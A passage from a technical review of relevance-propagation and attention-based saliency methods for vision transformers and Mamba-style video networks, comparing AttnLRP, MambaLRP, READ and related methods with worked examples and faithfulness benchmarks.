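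The practical objection mostly doesn't apply to Contrastive Excitation Backprop at the depths where people have tested it. That depends on the architecture, though, and a deeper stack of layers that mix information from the whole image could still reduce its maps to a few patterns.

Whether maps made with mixed rules depend on the network's weights varies between networks. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture of the kind Kohlbrenner and colleagues had recommended, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, signals from different starting points stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align only where the αβ rule took over. Randomising the weights changed the maps, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the fine structure within them stayed the same. This fits the finding that mixtures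 mark different areas for a cat and a dog. A reader can treat the marked region as evidence about the class, but can infer little from individual whiskers or strands of fur.

On ResNet-50 the mixture did not solve the problem. That network has a single fully connected layer, so the backward pass switches to the αβ rule almost at once. Its last convolutions work on a 7 by 7 grid, which a few 3 by 3 filters can span, so signals from different positions soon mix.

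Keeping more negative relevance would help, but on VGG-16 the setting α = 5, β = 4, which converged less, also gave noisier maps. The γ rule may be a better compromise. Binder and colleagues used it in the convolutional layers for their VGG-16 maps, lowering γ from 1 to 0.01 across these layers. At 0.01 the rule is nearly the basic rule, which does not converge. Sixt and colleagues did not measure the γ rule, so how much class information it preserves in a deep residual network remains open.

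## Video transformers and state-space networks, 2021 to 2026

The rules covered so far divide relevance among the terms of a sum. Apart from the LSTM's gates, the weights in that sum stay fixed after training. Transformers and state-space networks compute many of their weights from the clip, so a patch of a frame can affect the label both through its content and through the weights it helps set.

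A transformer cuts a picture into patches, or a video into small blocks that span several frames, and turns each into a vector called a token. In a self-attention layer, learned matrices convert every token into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys and uses the result to average the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Here d is the length of each key. Each row of A holds the weights that one token gives to all the tokens, and these weights sum to 1. Several of these attention computations, called heads, run in parallel, with a skip connection around them as in ResNet-50. The classifier usually takes as input one extra token, the class token, which has collected information from the others.

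Suppose the class token gives a weight of ¾ to a patch with the value 4 and ¼ to a patch with the value 2. The output is 3 + ½ = 3.5. Gradient times input assigns 3.5 to the values and another 3.5 to the weights, because the output is proportional to each of them, so the total is 7, twice the output. LRP's basic rule, which equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, therefore cannot be applied to attention unchanged.

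Layer normalisation causes the opposite error. It centres a vector and divides it by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. The gradient in the vector's direction is close to zero, so gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance.

### Relevance through an attention layer

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proved that the usual propagation rule conserves relevance when a layer adds two activations but not necessarily when it multiplies them. To fix this, they compute the relevance of both factors and rescale the two totals so that they add up to the incoming relevance. In a matrix product, each factor's total equals the incoming total, so the rescaling halves both. In the example, the weights and the values get 1.75 each.

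The same rescaling applies to skip connections, where the plain rule conserves total relevance but can produce very large values. If the two branches contribute 101 and −100 to a sum of 1, the plain rule turns a relevance of 1 into 101 and −100. After rescaling, the branches get about 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the values stable but gives positive relevance to the branch that opposed the output.

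The final map combines relevance with the gradient. For attention layer b, with relevance R and with ∇A as the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, Chefer and colleagues compute

Ā⁽ᵇ⁾ = I + mean over heads of (∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ ⊙ R⁽ᵇ⁾)⁺

The identity matrix I stands for the skip connection. Multiplying these matrices across all layers traces how information passed from token to token, and the class token's row of the product is the saliency map. Because the method multiplies by gradients and removes negative values, the map no longer conserves the class score. An earlier method, attention rollout, multiplies the raw attention matrices in the same way, so its map is the same for every class.

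They tested the maps on a vision transformer with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under the deletion curve for accuracy, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0%, against 20.1% for rollout, 34.1% for Grad-CAM and 41.9% for LRP with a z+-type rule. When they explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, their score improved to 16.0%, while LRP's changed by only 0.01 points. LRP's map hardly depended on the class, as Sixt and colleagues' results on convolutional networks would suggest.

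Most of the gain came from combining relevance with gradients. A version that used only the attention layer nearest the output still scored 18.0%.

### A rule for each operation

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) aimed to assign relevance to every neuron, including those outside the attention layers, and to keep negative values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers left out the blocks between attention layers, where much of the network's computation happens.

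AttnLRP also gives half the relevance of a product to each factor, a rule justified using Shapley values. It treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged. CP-LRP (2022) had already done this as a heuristic, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

Their rule for softmax is new. If x_i is the score that goes into the softmax and s_i the weight that comes out, then

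R(x_i) = x_i (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j))

In the example, scores of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of ¾ and ¼, whose relevances are 1.5 and 0.25. The first score receives a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − ¾ × 1.75), or about 0.2, and the second receives 0. The remaining relevance, about 1.5, is lost to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. Earlier rules that forced conservation at the softmax were often numerically unstable.

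CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it assigns all 3.5 points to the values and gives a patch no credit for attracting attention. Arras and colleagues had made the same choice for LSTM gates.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area is better.

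| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, ε rule | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP (perturbation) | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, γ rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ rule | 6.19 |

For images, nearly all the improvement comes from using the γ rule in the linear layers, which more than doubled CP-LRP's score. AttnLRP's new rules for softmax and products add only 0.13. They matter more in language models. On film reviews with LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72. The γ setting still needs tuning for vision transformers, and this test does not check whether the maps separate one class from another.

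Later papers address choices that these rules leave to convention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance through the graph of elementary operations that training software records, instead of using rules written for each kind of layer. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) splits relevance at a skip connection according to an estimate of how much each path contributed for the given input. It also weights attention heads by their gradients and by how narrowly they focus.

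### Attention maps for video

For video, researchers have often used attention directly because it is cheap. Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Emoception*, trained ViViT, a video transformer, to predict from six seconds of gameplay whether a player's arousal would rise, fall or stay the same. They judged LRP too expensive for this network and replaced relevance in Chefer and colleagues' formula with the raw attention weights:

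Rˡ = ReLU(Āˡ ⊙ Ḡˡ) + I

Āˡ is the attention in layer l averaged over heads, and Ḡˡ is the average gradient of the class score. The method scales each row to sum to 1, multiplies the matrices across layers and takes the class token's row as the map. Each ViViT token covers a patch over several consecutive frames, so the map has the same values for every frame in that block.

Some evidence supports leaving relevance out. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer's group later found that gradients and attention alone were more faithful in the layers where one sequence attends to another. Saving computation time is now a weaker reason to leave relevance out, because AttnLRP takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass.

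Averaging over heads before multiplying weights by gradients can also discard evidence, much as averaging over positions does in Grad-CAM. Suppose two heads give a token weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients of 1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so this layer adds nothing to the token's score. Multiplying within each head first gives 0.8 and −0.2, which average to 0.3.

Xia and colleagues claim "high explanatory fidelity" for the simplified map. A localisation test could hardly check this because nobody can draw a box around the evidence for rising arousal, so the only way to check it is to change the input.

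STAA (Wang and Liu, 2025) derives the importance of positions and frames from attention weights, using only a forward pass. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, Wijayasingha (2026) tested STAA's frame ranking on six Something-Something videos per class. The study restored frames one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and filled each gap with the nearest earlier restored frame. The table gives the area under the resulting curve of the predicted class's probability.

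| Order of frames | V-JEPA 2 | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|
| STAA | 0.468 | 0.385 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Random | 0.572 | 0.460 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.591 | 0.477 |
| Wijayasingha's search | 0.783 | 0.657 |

STAA did worse than a random order on both transformers. One likely reason is that an attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, but not how the value it receives affects the class score. The test may also give low scores to any ranking that groups neighbouring frames together. Adjacent frames look almost alike, so restoring the second adds little, while a random order soon restores frames from the beginning, middle and end of the action. Grad-CAM's poor result also fits this explanation.

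Wijayasingha's own method avoids the bunching by searching for a set of frames that work together. It starts with the whole clip and repeatedly removes the frame whose absence leaves the network most confident. It then restores frames in reverse order until the relative drop in probability is below a chosen threshold. For "approaching something with your camera", two frames were enough, one with the object far away and one with it close. The search optimises almost the same quantity the test measures, so its large lead is unsurprising.

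### The selective recurrence

The attention matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens, which becomes expensive for video. A 16-frame clip with 196 patches per frame has 3,137 tokens, including the class token, and so nearly ten million pairs per head. State-space networks process the tokens one after another and carry a state of fixed size:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, y_t = C_t h_t

*Mamba* (2023) made A, B and C depend on the current input, so that the network can selectively keep or ignore information. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. This selection again multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

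Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the places in Mamba where the total changes. They found three:

- **The activation function.** Mamba uses SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. Treating σ(x) as a constant restores 1.76.
- **The recurrence.** They treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants at their current values, which turns the selective recurrence into an ordinary linear one.
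- **The output gate.** Mamba multiplies the output of the recurrence by a gate computed from the same input, and the total doubles. They treat half of the product as a constant, which halves the relevance passed to each factor.

A program can make these changes by marking the constants in the forward pass and then computing gradient times input as usual. Like the LSTM rule, the rule for the recurrence gives a frame no credit for making the network forget earlier frames.

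With Vim-S, a Mamba network for still images, MambaLRP scored 4.72 on ImageNet in the same kind of test that Achtibat and colleagues used. The best attention-based method scored 2.68, and gradient times input scored −0.02. Removing the recurrence rule, which treats the selection as fixed, lowered MambaLRP's score to 0.14, while removing the gate rule or the SiLU rule left it above 4. The method therefore depends on the recurrence rule to work on this network. Relevance is still not exactly conserved, because of biases.

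### Reading the scan forwards

If the coefficients of the recurrence are constants, there is no need for a backward pass through it. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use this to explain VideoMamba, a video network that scans the tokens of a clip in both directions. The class token comes first in the sequence, so the forward scan reaches it before it has seen any of the video. The backward scan reaches it last, and its state there contains something from every token. Writing u_s for the input at step s and b_s for its coefficient, that final state is

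h = Σ_s q_s, with q_s = (a_{s+1} × a_{s+2} × … × a_last) b_s u_s

Each q_s is the amount one token contributed, reduced by every later step. In the three-frame chain used earlier for Excitation Backprop, READ splits the final memory of 3 into the same equal shares, 1 + 1 + 1, but its formula also works when contributions are negative.

READ next converts each contribution into points of class score. VideoMamba normalises the class token's vector before applying the classifier's weights, so a contribution that only lengthens the vector leaves the score unchanged and should get no credit. READ therefore uses the gradient of the normalised score instead of multiplying by the classifier's weights for the class. A typical block moves the vector by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%, too far for a gradient at one point to be accurate. READ averages the gradient along a straight path from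 the vector before the block to the vector after it, as in Integrated Gradients. Compared with the plain classifier weights, this raised spatial faithfulness on Kinetics from 0.396 to 0.433.

READ then makes three corrections. A small convolution before the scan mixes each token with its neighbours, so READ moves some of each token's credit back to those neighbours. It keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block. It also shrinks a score when blocks or channels contribute to it with opposite signs. If two blocks give a patch 3 and −2, the sum is 1 and the magnitudes total 5, so READ multiplies the sum by (1/5)² and gets 0.04.

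### What the sum across blocks leaves out

The decomposition is exact for the scan inside one block, but READ adds up the scores of all the blocks as if later blocks passed on earlier contributions unchanged. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result a first-order estimate. The scores may also be assigned to the wrong position. By the middle of the network, a token contains information that earlier scans brought from other patches and frames. READ assigns the score to the position where the class token picked up the information, which may differ from where it originated in the video. Rollout is meant to trace these transfers by multiplying matrices across layers.

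READ's handling of the gate raises a further doubt. Trędowicz and colleagues took 40 pairs of clips from each of two datasets and ran the network on one clip of each pair while freezing parts of the network at their values from the other. Freezing the gate alone made the network predict the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics. Freezing the selective coefficients did so in at most 2%. They take this as support for READ, because READ keeps the gate's value as a fixed multiplier. But a fixed multiplier assigns no relevance to the patches that set the gate, and those patches may be important evidence if the gate holds information about the class. MambaLRP does send relevance through the gate.

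READ's maps depend on the class. On Something-Something, the correlation between its maps for the most probable class and the runner-up was 0.45, lower than MambaLRP's 0.70 but higher than Integrated Gradients' 0.32.

READ's clearest advantage is memory. A backward pass must store the activations of every block, while READ can discard each block's state after adding up its contributions. On the medium VideoMamba, the version that does this needed 0.06 GB more than an ordinary forward pass, while a fast reimplementation of MambaLRP needed 7.01 GB more. Speed differed much less, with READ adding 172 milliseconds and MambaLRP 143. The text of *READ* gives 88 milliseconds per map for the medium network without this memory saving, but the full cost measurements list 88 as the total for the small network and 162 for the medium one.

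### Better in space or better in time

Trędowicz and colleagues measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. They ranked whole frames for the temporal score and patches within each frame for the spatial score. The table gives the results for the small VideoMamba. COIN is a collection of instructional videos.

| Method | Something-Something: time | Something-Something: space | Kinetics: time | Kinetics: space | COIN: time | COIN: space |
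|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.024 | −0.029 | −0.018 | −0.032 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.281 | 0.049 | 0.241 | 0.063 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.205 | 0.074 | 0.236 | 0.138 | 0.250 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.451 | 0.139 | 0.536 | 0.253 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.298 | 0.467 |

MambaLRP finds the important patches better than READ on all three datasets. READ finds the important frames better on COIN and barely better on Kinetics, but worse on Something-Something, where the order of events matters most. READ's lead on frames holds for the small and medium versions of the network, but with the tiny one MambaLRP scored higher on every dataset.

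### The first frame

The main argument for READ is that its maps peak on the first frame less often than those of Layer-CAM or MambaLRP. For the small network, tested on 300 Kinetics clips, the first frame had the highest relevance in 86.7% of clips under Layer-CAM, 67.0% under MambaLRP and 28.0% under READ. If the peak were equally likely to fall on any of the 16 frames, the figure would be 6.2%.

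The scan order explains the pattern. The backward scan starts with the last frame and reaches the first frame just before the class token. Suppose three identical frames each supply 2 and the state halves between frames. The class token then receives 2 from the first frame, 1 from the second and ½ from the third, so the first frame accounts for 57% of the total despite being identical to the others. READ reduces the effect because its contributions are signed, and the extra weight on early frames enlarges positive and negative contributions alike. It also divides each frame's score by the square root of the amount that could have reached the class token from that frame, regardless of the frame's content.

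On 40 clips of pure noise, the correlation between a frame's relevance and its position in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ with the Something-Something network. With the Kinetics network, the correlations were −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ, so READ still gave somewhat more relevance to earlier frames. Integrated Gradients put its peak on the first frame in 14.7% of the Kinetics clips, a smaller share than READ, but it ranked frames less faithfully.

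Trędowicz and colleagues call the preference a bias, but part of it may be accurate. If the state contains more from the first frame, the network may rely on that frame more, and a faithful map should show this. The extra relevance at the ends of C3D's clips raised the same question. Trędowicz and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked the frames more faithfully than READ, even though MambaLRP's peak fell on the first frame in 35.7% of clips and READ's did so about as often as chance would predict. The corrections and the division by position also lowered READ's score on that dataset from 0.174 to 0.154, although they raised it on Kinetics from 0.128 to 0.144.

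### Finding the steps of a task

The COIN dataset marks when each step of a task begins and ends. Trędowicz and colleagues used 300 clips to check whether the frame with the highest relevance fell within the annotated step.

| Method | Tiny | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 50.3% | 44.3% | 52.0% |
| Layer-CAM | 37.0% | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.0% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
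| MambaLRP | 50.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| READ | 59.3% | 53.3% | 58.3% |

MambaLRP's peak is no more likely than a random frame to fall within the step. About half of the sampled frames lie within a step, so random pointing would score about 50%, and with 300 clips a result can easily differ from its true value by 3 points. The low 44.3% for the small network is therefore mostly luck, and READ's 53.3% is too close to 50% to be a clear success. READ's results with the other two networks are more convincing. MambaLRP does better when the whole relevance profile is scored instead of only the peak. For the small network, 55% of its positive relevance falls inside the step, compared with 59.5% for READ.

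The first frame probably accounts for some of these differences. When a control map is the same in every frame, software usually picks the first frame as the peak. That control scored 7.3%, which suggests that the first frame rarely belongs to a step, perhaps because many videos begin with an introduction. With the small network, Layer-CAM put its peak on the first frame in 71.7% of COIN clips. If those peaks hit 7% of the time and the rest 50%, its score would be about 19%, close to the 17.7% it got. A method that avoided the first frame and otherwise guessed would score about 51%, so avoiding that frame can't fully explain READ's results with the tiny and medium networks.

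The COIN scores are also not comparable with results on the full test set. COIN is a list of YouTube videos, and 7,587 of the 10,526 on the list that Trędowicz and colleagues used were no longer available, leaving only 706 test clips. All the tests used VideoMamba with a class token. A network that averages over all its tokens has no single final state to unroll, so it would need a different construction.
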